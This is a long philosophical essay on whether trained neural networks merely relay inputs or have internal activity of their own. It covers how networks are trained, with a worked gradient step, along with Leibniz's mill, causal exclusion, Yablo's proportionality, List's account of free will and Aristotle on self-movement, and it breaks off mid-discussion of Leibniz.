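# Are trained neural networks merely mechanical, or do they have genuine internal activity?

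## The question and how trained networks work

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another by multiplication, addition and a few other simple operations. Today's chatbots, translation services and image recognisers use neural networks. A training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a network over millions or billions of examples until its outputs are mostly right. Programmers do not write down how the network should do its task.

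Philosophers, biologists and AI researchers disagree about how to describe a trained neural network. Some hold that it only passes causes along from input to output, and that whatever it seems to do by itself is done by the people who designed, trained and prompted it. Others hold that some of what it does is its own activity, even though every step is arithmetic.

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, takes the sceptical view that input-output mappings learned from data fully characterise how language models operate, and that their outputs have only a derived meaning. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, likewise treats AI systems as complex tools for purposes that people set from outside. Clark (2025), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, disagrees in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, calling current AI "a real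 and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He bases this mostly on how complex and unpredictable the systems are, which is weak support on its own because the weather is also complex and unpredictable. Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, make a more careful case. They see little reason to deny that even a robot vacuum cleaner is an agent in some sense, provided one keeps its limits in mind. It maps the room, checks the dust and switches itself on, which distinguishes it from a speck of dust in a draught even when the two follow similar paths.

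Nobody in this dispute denies the arithmetic, so it is the place to start.

### Weights, activations and the forward pass

A network consists of layers of small units. Each unit takes the numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results, and applies a fixed function to the sum (a common one replaces negative numbers with zero). Training sets the weights, which then stay the same from one use to the next. The numbers the units compute for a particular input are called activations, and they are temporary. One run from input to output is called a forward pass.

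A language model is a neural network that processes text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. In the transformer, the usual design for language models, a step called attention mixes information between tokens at every layer. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give the example "The student chose the class because it was easy", in which attention can use the numbers for "class" to update the numbers for "it". After the last layer, the model produces a probability for every token that could come next. After "To be or not to", the token "be" should get the highest probability.

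The network outputs only those probabilities. A separate rule picks one token, either the most probable or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, and adds it to the text. Then the network runs again on the longer text. A reply of three hundred tokens takes about three hundred forward passes.

It is easy to misjudge what this procedure leaves inside the model between tokens. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a user who tells a chatbot to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and to reply only "DONE". Suppose the selection rule always picks the most probable token until the user asks for the number, and draws at random only for the answer. Every game then has the same text, and so the same model state, up to the question, but the answers can differ. The model therefore had not already chosen 7 in one game and 4 in another; the random draw produced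 that difference. The model may well lean towards 7 in every game, and that lean is a fact about its inner state, but the particular number drawn is not.

### One gradient step by hand

Training usually starts from random weights. Gradient descent, the standard method, measures the error in the output, calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower that error, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it.

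Two weights are enough to show the whole procedure. Take a network with one input *x*, one inner unit *h* and one output *y*:

*h* = max(0, *w*₁ × *x*)

*y* = *w*₂ × *h*

Suppose the weights start at *w*₁ = 0.5 and *w*₂ = 3, and the training example pairs the input 2 with the correct output 4. The forward pass gives *h* = 0.5 × 2 = 1 and *y* = 3 × 1 = 3. The error, measured as the squared difference, is (3 − 4)² = 1.

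Next come the slopes. The error changes with the output at a rate of 2 × (3 − 4) = −2, so raising the output lowers the error. The output changes with *w*₂ at a rate equal to *h*, which is 1. It changes with *w*₁ at a rate of *w*₂ × *x*, which is 6, because anything that happens at the inner unit gets multiplied by 3 on its way out. Multiplying along the chain gives a slope of −2 for *w*₂ and −12 for *w*₁. With a step size of 0.01, the update subtracts 0.01 times the slope from each weight:

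*w*₁ = 0.5 + 0.12 = 0.62

*w*₂ = 3 + 0.02 = 3.02

A second forward pass on the same input gives *h* = 1.24 and *y* ≈ 3.74. The error has dropped from 1 to about 0.07.

Training a large language model follows the principle above, but the model has billions of weights, and an efficient procedure called backpropagation computes all the slopes in one backward sweep. In pretraining, each example is a stretch of text, and the correct output is the token that came next. The error is large when the model gave that token a low probability. Developers repeat this over trillions of words from books, websites and computer code. The resulting model continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training then adjusts the same weights using example conversations to imitate, human rankings of rival answers, and often rewards for working through hard problems step by step.

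The objective used to train a system does not fully describe what the system does. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a system trained to predict the next token does nothing except predict tokens. That inference also ignores post-training. The training objective therefore can't be used to rule out inner sophistication, but this alone gives no reason to believe there is any.

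Many current products wrap the model in further software. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, define an agentic model as a language model plus a "harness", the code that writes prompts for it, runs the tools it calls, stores its notes and feeds the results back in. The harness repeats this cycle of reasoning, acting and observing without a person stepping in each time, so the system can work for hours after one instruction. The model's weights usually stay fixed throughout, while the text and stored memory that each forward pass receives change.

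### Grown, not built

In the two-weight example, a person chose the layout, the error measure, the training example and the step size, but nobody chose the value 0.62. Likewise, people write the architecture, objective and update rule for the largest models and select the data, but they do not write the resulting weights. This is what researchers mean when they say that networks are grown rather than built.

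Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, credits the phrase to Chris Olah, a fellow co-founder of Anthropic, and compares training to gardening. A gardener chooses the species, water, light and trellis, but cannot predict the plant's exact shape from those choices. The comparison fails on access, because no botanist can read the state of every cell in a plant. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers know every weight of a network exactly, can repeat any run perfectly and can change any number midway. Even so, researchers mostly cannot explain how the network does what it does.

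In *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, Trott has mixed feelings about the metaphor for a related reason: it conveys that something is missing from our understanding, but not what. Trott instead imagines engineers who train a contraption of cogs and levers to give off certain patterns of exhaust fumes, and are surprised to find that it has also started driving around, moving in ways that suit its inputs. They can see each cog but don't know which ones steer the machine, or why training it to produce fumes led it to steer at all.

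The metaphor rules out the idea that a programmer wrote the network's responses in advance, but it doesn't show that the network has activity of its own. Amodei's list of things that people understand in principle but not in detail includes snowflakes, and a snowflake has an intricate form that nobody designed, yet it does nothing one would call its own. A sceptic can also argue that the weights came from the data and the update rule, which were as much outside the network as a programmer would have been.

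### Three senses of internal activity

Philosophers usually discuss this question in terms of agency. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, the standard conception explains action in terms of intentionality, though beings incapable of intentional action also seem to show genuine agency. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) adopts another common contrast from earlier work, between an act that an agent performs and a mere happening with purely mechanical causes. If "mechanical" covers anything whose steps can be written as arithmetic, a neural network's outputs are mere happenings by definition, regardless of what studying the network might show.

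"Internal activity" has at least three meanings. In the causal sense, a system is active if its inner states affect what it does, beyond passing the input along. In the source sense, it is active if what it does begins within it. In the ownership sense, it is active if what it does serves its own goals or norms.

Debates among biologists already separate the last two senses. Moss (2024), in *Concepts of Agency*, describes a scale by the philosopher Samir Okasha on which the most minimal agent is any source of action whose motive force is internal, while richer concepts add norms that the action can meet or fail. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, offer a simple test for the source sense. A rat presses a lever with its paw, or an experimenter takes hold of the paw and moves it. Only the first movement counts as the rat's behaviour, because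 its main cause lies inside the rat.

A rock rolling downhill has none of the three. Its shape affects its path, but gravity and the slope move it. No changing inner state steers it, and nothing counts as success for it.

A wound clock comes closer to having genuine internal activity. The tension of its spring and the position of its gears determine how its hands move, and the spring drives them without a push from outside, although somebody had to wind it. But telling the time is the owner's goal, and the clock is no worse off if it runs ten minutes fast.

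A thermostat has an inner state that affects what it does. A metal strip bends with the temperature and closes a circuit at a point that depends on the setting. The thermostat still switches only in response to a change in the room. Lockery and Stich describe a friend whose thermostat opens the garage door on warm days. The purpose belongs to the friend, who may want to cool the house, let the dog out or play a joke, and the strip bends the same way in each case.

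The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims straight for about a second, tumbles for a tenth of a second, then swims again. *Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* explains how it finds food this way. Small chemical tags on its receptors record conditions from a few seconds ago, and if the concentration of an attractant has risen since, the cell delays its next tumble. Two cells in identical water can therefore behave differently because their recent pasts differ, which is activity in the causal sense. Egbert (2013), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, cites experimental evidence that the state of the cell's own metabolism also drives its movement, which is some activity in the source sense. The bacterium is also the strongest candidate so far for ownership, because swimming towards food keeps it alive. Some proponents of biological agency claim that neither physiological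 and developmental mechanisms nor natural selection can explain the goal-directed activity of organisms. *Biological agency*, a critique of their work, finds this claim theoretically unsound and unsupported by current biology.

The chatbot is the disputed case. Its inner states clearly matter in one way, because models with different weights answer the same prompt differently. Experiments on its activations are needed to find out whether they do more than relay the prompt. In the source sense, a model on its own computes nothing until it receives a prompt. In an agent system, though, most of what the model reads may be its own earlier output and the results of its own actions, so it is less clear what started the hundredth step. People disagree most about ownership. *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?* concludes that apparent agency in machines comes from outside them and reflects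 the humans who made them. Chai and Railton accept that people still specify most of the goals of today's AI agents, but deny that this has to be so.

A system can be active in one of these senses without being active in the others. The thermostat has causal activity, but each of its actions starts outside it. The clock's motion starts inside it and serves someone else. When a bacterium swims after passing sugar, the trigger is external, but the benefit is the cell's own. An argument that rules out one sense may therefore not rule out the others. Even if a prompt triggers every reply a network gives, the network's inner states can still help produce that reply. Similarly, proof of elaborate inner planning would not show whose goals the plans serve.

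### Consciousness and autonomy

None of these definitions mentions experience, so a system could satisfy all of them without having any. Millière and Buckner hold that even if language models have some limited agency, they need not be conscious, and Clark says that the argument for treating AI as a creature does not depend on sentience. Some authors do link agency to consciousness. Rehak, for example, counts a moment of conscious decision among the requirements for agency, which rules out any network without consciousness, whatever its inner states do. Autonomy is separate from both agency and consciousness. Rehak traces the engineers' use of the word to factory automation, where an autonomous system had more freedom over the means while people still set the goals. Chai and Railton use it for working more or less without outside control. A driverless taxi that picks its own route and brakes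 without human input is autonomous by either standard, even though the passenger chose the destination.

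## Does being a mechanism rule out activity?

People who deny that neural networks do anything of their own often argue that the networks only multiply matrices. A matrix is a table of numbers, in this case the weights of one layer, and multiplying it by the layer's inputs gives the layer's weighted sums. The argument is slightly wrong, because networks also apply fixed functions between layers, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Without these functions, all the matrices could be combined into one, and a hundred layers could compute nothing that a single layer couldn't. But the functions are arithmetic too, so a sceptic can add them to the argument without weakening it.

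Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. A trained network turns inputs into outputs by arithmetic alone.
2. The input, the weights and the rules of arithmetic completely determine the output, apart from any random draw that picks the token.
3. If a lower-level description completely accounts for a result, no other description of what produced the result is true.
4. "The network did something of its own" is another description of what produced the result.

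It follows that the network did nothing of its own. The slogan expresses the first two premises, and few people would dispute either. The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which people rarely state.

Premise 3 is hard to believe once it is stated. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, points out that a computer has several levels of description. Electricity flows through microchips, engineers interpret the flow as binary logical operations, and above those operations are the applications people use. Matrix multiplication belongs to one of the higher levels. A physicist could describe the same run as currents in transistors, without mentioning weights, and that description would be just as complete. So if premise 3 were true, it would be false that the network multiplies matrices. A sceptic could restrict the premise to descriptions that mention agency, but that would assume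 what the argument is meant to prove.

Rejecting premise 3 means only that the arithmetic doesn't settle whether a higher-level description is true. It would still be unjustified to say that a pocket calculator hopes for an even number, and claims about what a network does still need their own evidence.

### Descartes's animals and Leibniz's mill

The idea that a thing can work mechanically or act, but not both, is much older than computers. In *Discourse on the Method* (1637), Descartes treated human and animal bodies as machines made by God, far better arranged than any that people build. He thought that the heartbeat, digestion and much bodily movement needed no rational soul, and that animals had no such soul.

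Descartes reached this verdict on animals by applying two tests, not simply by calling them machines. First, a machine might cry out that it hurts when someone touches it in a certain place, but it could never arrange words to suit whatever people said to it. Second, a machine would fail at some tasks even if it beat people at others, because its organs need a particular arrangement for each action, whereas reason works on every occasion. Animals failed both tests, so he concluded that nature acts in them through the arrangement of their organs, much as a clock made of wheels and weights measures time more exactly than people can.

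Millière and Buckner observe that language models appear to challenge the claim about speech. A present-day follower of Descartes would have to accept that a machine has reason or admit that the tests do not detect it. Neither option supports the slogan about matrix multiplication, because Descartes based his argument on what machines could not do. He did share the slogan's underlying picture, though, since he thought that the rational soul could not come from matter and that God had to create it separately.

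In *Monadology* (1714), Leibniz gave an argument that does not depend on behaviour. He imagined a machine that could think, feel and perceive, enlarged in proportion until a person could walk around inside it as in a mill. The visitor would find only parts pushing one another, and nothing that explains a perception. Leibniz concluded that perception belongs only to simple substances, which have no parts and whose changes come from an inner principle.

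A neural network is close to a real version of Leibniz's mill, because researchers can read every weight and activation in it and see only numbers. The thought experiment shows that looking at the parts one by one may not reveal what the whole can do. But it shows that perception is absent only if we assume that a visitor would recognise perception on seeing the parts that produce it. Crane, in *Leibniz and the Problem of Consciousness*, finds the argument about as question-begging as an argument can get, because the view under attack is precisely that parts pushing one another explain perception. Crane borrows John Searle's analogy of someone small enough to walk around a water molecule, who would find nothing there to explain wetness even though the molecular structure may explain it.

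Duncan, in *Leibniz's Mill Arguments Against Materialism*, finds two arguments behind Leibniz's mill example. In a letter of 1702, Leibniz relied on his own definition of perception as the expression of many things in something simple. By that definition a mill cannot perceive, because it has parts, but no materialist would accept the definition. In the *New Essays*, he argued that matter does not naturally think, because nobody can conceive how sizes, shapes and motions would combine to produce thought. Duncan notes that a few lines earlier Leibniz had used the same reasoning to deny that matter has the gravitational pull Newton attributed to it, because nobody could explain such a pull mechanically. Leibniz was wrong about gravity. As Duncan says, this does not mean he was also wrong about the mind, but the case shows how unreliable people are at judging what has no explanation.

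In *Monadology*, Leibniz also attributes "internal actions" to simple substances, which connects his mill argument to the question of whether a mechanism can be active. According to *Leibniz on Internal Action and Why Mills Can't Think*, the argument rests on the premises that perception is active and matter is passive. If that reading is right, the argument can't prove that mechanisms are passive, because it already assumes that matter is passive.

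### Activities as parts of mechanisms

Many philosophers of science now treat activities as part of what a mechanism is. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking About Mechanisms*, define a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce changes from a starting condition to a finishing one. Their main examples come from biology. When one neuron signals to another, it releases molecules that drift across a gap and bind to receptors, and the binding changes the voltage of the receiving cell. The molecules and receptors are entities, and drifting and binding are activities. A list of the entities and their properties at each stage would leave out how one stage brings about the next.

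"Thinking about Mechanisms" states that "mechanisms do things." It counts activities as types of causes and holds that an object is a cause only through what it does. Penicillin, for example, clears up pneumonia through what it does to the bacteria. The paper also warns against thinking of mechanisms only as systems that push and pull, which is how Leibniz pictured his mill.

On this definition, a mechanism must include activities, so being a mechanism doesn't rule out activity. Machamer and colleagues confine their claims to molecular biology and neurobiology and leave cognition as an open question. Millière and Buckner apply the definition to neural networks. The phenomenon to explain is the network's behaviour on some task, and the mechanism is usually a circuit, a part of the network causally responsible for that behaviour. For example, a language model given "The keys to the cabinet"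 should continue with "are" and not "is", even though the nearest noun is singular. Researchers have found circuits that handle this kind of agreement.

This definition uses "activity" as a technical term for whatever produces change, so the rusting of a nail involves activities too. That refutes the claim that *nothing* in a network acts, but it does not show that a network's inner states do more than relay the prompt, or that anything begins inside the network. It also leaves open whether the activity is the network's own. For Machamer and colleagues, pumping blood counts as the heart's function because it contributes to something that one already takes to be important. They do not say whose judgment of importance counts, which is the point in dispute for a chatbot.

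### The redescription fallacy

Other sceptics start from training instead of arithmetic, and conclude from the next-token objective that a model cannot also be reasoning. They commit the redescription fallacy, because they treat one true description of the system as the only one, which is also the mistake in premise 3. Their conclusion would not follow even for a model that had only been pretrained. Text from the internet contains translations and worked sums. To predict such passages well, a network has to get the translations and sums right, and the objective does not limit how it does so. A model may therefore learn to translate even though nobody trained it specifically to translate.

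Some arguments from a network's design are sound. Millière and Buckner mention results in complexity theory which prove that transformers cannot solve certain problems unless developers change the architecture or the way the model generates its answers. They also discuss "Blockhead", an imaginary machine described by the philosopher Ned Block, which holds intelligent conversations by looking up each remark in a database of all possible exchanges and giving the stored reply. Its answers could be as good as a person's, but it produces them without working anything out. Language models differ from Blockhead because they produce text that is absent from their training data and can memorise only a limited amount, though they do memorise some passages word for word.

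Blockhead shows that the details of a mechanism can count against a claim about what a system is doing. But those details have to come from studying the particular system. A machine that looks up its answers and one that works them out are both mechanisms, so the fact that a language model is a mechanism is no reason to think it looks up its answers, as Blockhead does.

### Four kinds of debunking argument

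*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) classifies arguments of this family. It discusses mental states such as belief and pain, but its analysis also applies to activity in the causal sense, because both disputes concern whether an inner state helps to explain behaviour. A debunking argument accepts that a model behaves as if it had a certain mental state, but cites the causes of that behaviour as a reason not to conclude that the model really has the state.

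Superfluity arguments hold that something else already explains the behaviour, so there is no need to suppose the mental state. Exclusion arguments hold that a system with this history or make-up could not have the state at all. Sceptics can base either kind on how developers trained the model or on how it works now:

| | Superfluity | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Based on training** | Reports of experience are no evidence that a model is conscious, because it learned to predict text that contains such reports. | Coherent text is no evidence that a model understands language, because understanding comes only from a history of real communication, which the model lacks. |
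| **Based on mechanism** | Apparent assertions are no evidence that a model has beliefs, because next-token prediction fully explains them. | Avoiding "pain" in a game is no evidence that a model feels pain, because matrix multiplication is a disembodied process and only embodied systems can feel pain. |

The slogan about matrix multiplication is usually used as a superfluity argument based on mechanism. Grzankowski and colleagues set two conditions for such an argument to work. The first, Competition, is that accepting either the debunking explanation or the mental one means rejecting the other. The second, Better Explanation, is that the debunking explanation is the better of the two.

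A mechanistic explanation of behaviour often does not compete with a psychological one. Most people accept that the same human action can be explained by what the person wanted and by what their neurons did. A sceptic about language models therefore has to accept that neuroscience debunks human minds as well, or explain why the two levels conflict in a network but not in a brain. The argument that a model does not reason because it was trained to predict text has a similar problem. Predicting what comes after "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic task, and predicting the last word of a syllogism about Socrates is a logical one. A model may fail to learn logic from such examples, but its being trained on prediction does not show that it failed.

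The usual case for Better Explanation is simplicity, since an explanation without mental states makes fewer assumptions. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that simplicity decides only between explanations that are otherwise equally good, and "it multiplies matrices" is a poor explanation in other ways. It is compatible with every possible output, so it can't predict which one the model will produce. Suppose a model passes a Sally-Anne test, in which someone moves a marble while its owner is away and the model must say where the owner will look for it. The hypothesis that the model tracks what characters believe predicts that it will also do well on other stories about false beliefs. A sceptic may answer that the mechanical explanation also makes a prediction, that the model will fail when the details change. But that prediction comes from the hypothesis that the model matches surface patterns,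 and matrix multiplication is compatible with either hypothesis.

This reply works against the slogan but not against the full calculation. Someone with all the weights and enough time could predict every output exactly, which no hypothesis about tracking beliefs could do. But a single run of the calculation doesn't show which of its billions of numbers mattered, or how much they could have varied without changing the answer. This missing information is central to the causal version of the argument.

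Grzankowski and colleagues concede that debunking can succeed, for example against a model's reports of experience. The training data contain many first-person descriptions of feelings, which plausibly fully explain why a model can produce such reports. This explanation does compete with the idea that the model produces them because it is conscious. Reasoning seems different because a system that reliably completes new syllogisms must do something that works like inference, whereas a system without pain can still write sentences about pain. The same debunking should apply when a chatbot writes that it wanted or decided something, because human writing is also full of such statements.

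An exclusion argument needs a premise about what a mental state requires, and that premise is often harder to defend than the conclusion. In the "stochastic parrots" paper, Emily Bender and colleagues argued that a language model's text cannot be based on any model of the reader's state of mind, because its training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that a network might learn to represent people's intentions while learning to predict what they write, or later, when developers train it on human preferences. The argument about pain depends on whether experience requires a body. Language models clearly have no bodies, but researchers disagree about whether experience requires one. If it does, the argument succeeds, so the reply shows only that sceptics have more to prove. Grzankowski and colleagues accept attributing beliefs and desires to language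 models in an undemanding sense of those words, but urge much more caution about consciousness.

### The causal exclusion argument

A more careful sceptic can drop premise 3 and accept that many descriptions of a network are true, but hold that only the lowest-level one picks out a cause. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim made the best-known argument of this kind, about the human mind. He denied that the argument needs much metaphysics, writing that the problem "arises from the very notion of causal explanation" (quoted in Beakley 2002, *Is There a Problem with Mental Causation?*).

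In *The Seven Habits of Highly Effective Thinkers*, Yablo introduces the argument with a boy from a Ray Bradbury novel who stands in his grandparents' cupola and orders the town to wake up. Lights come on and the courthouse clock booms. The turning cogwheel and the swinging clapper guarantee the boom, so the boy's orders contribute nothing to it. Then he decides to point east, and his finger moves. Earlier physical events guarantee that movement too, so his decision seems to contribute nothing to it either.

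For a neural network, the argument runs as follows:

1. *Closure.* The activations at one layer, together with the weights, guarantee the network's output.
2. *Distinctness.* A higher-level state, such as representing the subject of a sentence as plural, is not the same thing as any particular set of activations, because other activations could have realised it.
3. *Exclusion.* If factors distinct from a state guarantee an outcome, that state is causally irrelevant to the outcome.
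4. *Conclusion.* The higher-level state is causally irrelevant to the output.

If this argument is sound, a network has no activity, in the causal sense, above the level of individual numbers. But the argument applies equally well to people, with neurons in place of activations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation*, people would then be little more than passive observers of what their bodies do, and it would make little sense to hold them responsible. The argument therefore can't show that networks are passive and people are not.

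To keep higher-level causes, one has to reject a premise. Closure is very secure for a network, since anyone can rerun the calculation and get the same result. One could reject distinctness and say that the higher-level state is the set of activations that realises it on a given occasion. Yablo regards this as avoiding the problem, which was how states that differ from physical states could still be causes. The remaining option is to reject the exclusion premise, which some philosophers do by accepting that an action can have two sufficient causes, one mental and one physical. Grzankowski and colleagues report that many would rather accept this double causation than deny that people's wants cause their actions. They quote Jerry Fodor, for whom the denial would mean "the end of the world". Yablo offers a reason to reject the exclusion premise that is easier to accept.

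### Sophie the pigeon

The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021) presents Yablo's best-known example. Sophie is a pigeon trained to peck at red targets and nothing else. Her trainer shows her a scarlet target, and she pecks. One can say that the target's red colour caused her to peck, or that its scarlet colour did.

Sophie learned to respond to red, so it would be absurd to call the target's redness causally irrelevant to her peck. Yet the exclusion premise implies this, because the target's being scarlet was enough to guarantee the peck, and being scarlet is not the same as being red. The premise fails here because being scarlet is a way of being red, so the redness is already part of what guaranteed the peck.

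Yablo has a test for which of two such candidates is the better cause. One candidate "screens off" another if the effect would still have happened had the first occurred without the second. If the target had been crimson, it would have been red without being scarlet, and Sophie would still have pecked, so red screens off scarlet. If it had been green, it would have been coloured without being red, and she would not have pecked, so being coloured does not screen off red. Red is *proportional* to the effect, while scarlet is too specific to be the cause and being coloured is too general. Yablo holds that the claim about red is at least preferable, and he also holds the stronger view that it is true and the claim about scarlet is false.

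The more general cause is not always the proportional one, so we have to find out what the bird responds to. If a second pigeon had learned to peck only at scarlet, it would not peck at a crimson target. Scarlet would then be the proportional cause of its pecking, because red would be too general.

Yablo suggests that a mental state is related to its brain state roughly as red is related to scarlet. Someone in pain winces, and would still have winced if slightly different neurons had realised the same pain. The exact brain state therefore includes detail that made no difference to the wince.

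Even the two-weight network from the worked example of gradient descent has causes of this kind. After its one training step, the weights were 0.62 and 3.02. If the input is −3, the sum at the inner unit is 0.62 × −3 = −1.86. The fixed function replaces this negative number with zero, so the output is zero. A sum of −1 or −4 would have given the same output, and any positive sum would have given a positive one. The output was therefore zero because the sum was negative, regardless of its exact value. So even in plain arithmetic, the most detailed description need not give the best cause. But this proves little about activity, since the inner unit only passes on a fact about the input.

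For a language model, the test would be whether it still continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" when its activations change but still encode that the subject is plural, and whether it stops when they no longer do. Researchers can run this test by intervening on the activations, and Millière and Buckner report that erasing information about grammatical number impairs subject-verb agreement.

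Critics have attacked the comparison with colours. Nothing can be scarlet and crimson all over at once, but *Crimson brain, red mind* argues that the physical states behind a mental state do not exclude one another in this way. *Determination and mental causation* (1997) also concludes that the comparison fails on two common accounts of what mental states are. Tiehen (2011), in *Disproportional mental causation*, gives counterexamples in which a mental state causes something without being proportional to it, and recommends denying that mental and physical causes compete at all.

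These objections may well refute Yablo's account of how minds relate to brains, but they don't revive the exclusion argument. We can ask whether an effect would still have happened if the underlying detail had been different, without deciding whether brain states relate to mental states as shades relate to a colour. Tiehen's alternative also lets mental states be causes, under less strict conditions than Yablo's.

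### List's three conditions

List applies difference-making to AI as part of an account of free will. List proposes three conditions as jointly necessary and sufficient for free will. *Intentional agency* means acting towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. *Alternative possibilities* means having different courses of action to choose from. *Causal control* means that the agent's intentional states are the difference-making causes of what it does. Someone who plans a crime normally meets all three conditions, unlike a sleepwalker who causes an accident. List leaves open whether any current AI system meets them.

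Causal control is the condition closest to activity in the causal sense. A mental state is a difference-making cause of an action if the person would not have performed the action without it, and would still have performed the action with it in other similar circumstances. For example, when a committee member raises an arm to vote yes, the arm would have stayed down without the intention to vote yes, and would still have gone up with that intention even if some neurons had fired differently. For an AI system, the question is whether its actions are always best explained by low-level states of the algorithm, or sometimes by higher-level states that represent the world or a goal. The argument that higher-level states sometimes provide the best explanation is mostly conditional. List observes that systems whose actions vary with their goals would be easier to explain, which gives engineers a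 reason to build such systems but is not evidence that they already have.

List adapts an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett to decide whether a system meets the conditions. Dennett counted anything as an intentional system if treating it as one is useful for predicting it in many ways. List takes such success as evidence of agency rather than what makes something an agent, just as the success of explanations that mention gravity is evidence that gravity exists.

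One objection to intentional agency is that a language model may have no stable beliefs or goals if it is a stochastic parrot, whose outputs merely fit its inputs statistically, and if it answers different prompts inconsistently. Following the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann, List replies that training could produce accurate internal states as a by-product, because they could help a model predict tokens. A given model could therefore have beliefs, but only a study of its inner states can show whether it does.

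Another objection is that a deterministic program never has alternatives, because its present state fixes what it does next. List's answer is again to separate levels. Describing a system by its beliefs and goals leaves out most of the underlying detail, so a single state at this higher level is compatible with many low-level states, which may lead to different actions. More than one next step is then possible at the level of agency, even though each low-level state permits only one.

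This answer does not by itself show that a system has choices. As List acknowledges, the point about levels holds for systems in general, including a tossed coin. The description "spinning in the air" is compatible with both heads and tails, but the coin has no choice. Intentional agency must therefore be what turns open possibilities into options, and the case for AI depends on that condition. Open alternatives are also in some tension with causal control, which requires an intention to settle the action reliably. The two conditions fit together most easily if the alternatives are open before the intention forms and the intention then settles which one happens.

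List also considers whether the account is too generous, and denies free will to chess programs and thermostats because one can explain them just as well, and more simply, without mentioning choice. This holds even though a chess program evaluates the legal moves and picks the best by some measure, which sounds like choosing, and one could say that a thermostat "believes" the room is too cold and "wants" it warmer. On List's account, a system has free will only if treating it as an agent that makes choices is clearly the better explanation. List adds that this could be true of an AI system too complex for any other explanation to be practical.

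The problem with that addition is that what is practical depends on who is doing the explaining. If researchers found a short, non-agential account of how a chatbot works, the grounds for calling it an agent would disappear even though the chatbot hadn't changed. List can reply that only the evidence would have changed, and that people had been mistaken before. But then complexity was never good evidence of agency, only a reason nobody could rule it out. Proportionality is a better standard, because whether an output would have survived a change in the low-level detail is a fact about the network, regardless of how well anyone understands it.

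Finally, many AI systems act only when someone prompts them. The philosopher Sven Nyholm argues that people should therefore see such machines as partners in a collaboration that humans start and supervise, rather than as acting on their own. List replies that a system needs to meet the three conditions only while it is making choices, and compares the time between prompts to an animal's hibernation. List also imagines a military drone that watches a coastline for long periods and responds to threats that nobody defined in advance. The drone is the better example, because a hibernating animal's own body wakes it, while a chatbot stays idle until a message arrives.

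## What it means for activity to begin inside a system

Many sceptics think a chatbot's activity doesn't begin inside it, because it stays idle until someone prompts it. They can hold this view and still accept that a network's inner states affect its output, since they think something outside always sets those states going. Whether they are right depends on what it takes for a system to start its own activity.

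Philosophers call activity that begins inside a system self-movement. *Aristotle's De Motu Animalium* (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that a self-mover sets itself in motion. A person who moves a chair, by contrast, sets something else in motion.

A system can be complex inside without starting its own activity. A cathedral organ has thousands of pipes and makes no sound until someone plays it. Looking further inside for a starting point doesn't help either. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* traces a human movement back from the muscles to the motor neurons to the motor cortex, and finds no clear criterion for where to stop. Feedback loops don't supply one, because circular causation occurs in all kinds of physical systems. The paper proposes a higher level with its own laws that acts down on the parts, but so far this is a mathematical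 model, and no one has found such a level in a brain.

Randomness is not self-movement either. Nothing outside a radium atom determines when it decays, but the atom can neither trigger nor prevent the decay. Unpredictability partly reflects what observers know. A pendulum with a second pendulum hanging from its end swings so erratically that nobody can forecast its path for long, yet it only carries on from the push that started it.

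### Aristotle on animals and puppets

In *Physics*, Aristotle counted animals as self-movers but denied that anything moves itself as a whole, because it would have to cause and undergo the same change at once, like a teacher learning a lesson while teaching it. A self-mover must therefore have one part that moves another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the sequence in an animal begins when it perceives something it wants. The perception heats or chills the body, which Aristotle took to be the bodily side of desire, and this change works the tendons and joints. The soul starts the sequence without itself moving, somewhat as a hinge stays still while the door turns. Since Aristotle expected one part of a self-mover to act on another, finding this inside a network doesn't count against the network being a self-mover.

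Aristotle also said that anything that can make itself walk can also make itself not walk. Fire fails this test because it rises whenever nothing blocks it. The cause of its rising is whatever made it light in weight or removed the obstacle, much as someone who pulls away a pillar makes the roof fall. A sceptic could similarly say that training gave a language model a tendency to continue text, and a prompt lets that tendency operate.

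In *On the Motion of Animals*, Aristotle compares animals with automatic puppets, in which a tiny movement releases levers and makes twisted strings strike one another. An animal's bones are like the levers, and its tendons are like the strings. But a puppet's parts don't change in character, while an animal's parts swell with heat and shrink with cold as it perceives and imagines things. Even the thought of something can make a person shudder. A network partly resembles both, since its weights stay fixed while it works but its activations change with every input.

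Aristotle thought animals could move themselves even when something outside them contributed to the movement. He considered the objection that a resting animal gets up although nothing outside has moved it, and answered that some part of an animal is always in motion, perhaps because of its surroundings. He added that animals sleep while they digest and wake when the nourishment spreads through the body, so even waking movement has its first origin outside. A standard that allowed no outside contribution would exclude the animals that the idea of self-movement was meant to describe.

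### Leibniz's inner principle and Kant's turnspit

In *Monadology*, Leibniz argues that simple substances change continually from an inner principle alone, because no external cause can influence them inwardly. No brain or computer meets this condition, since sights, sounds and prompts all change what goes on inside them. This definition of internal activity is clear, but it cannot distinguish one physical system from another.

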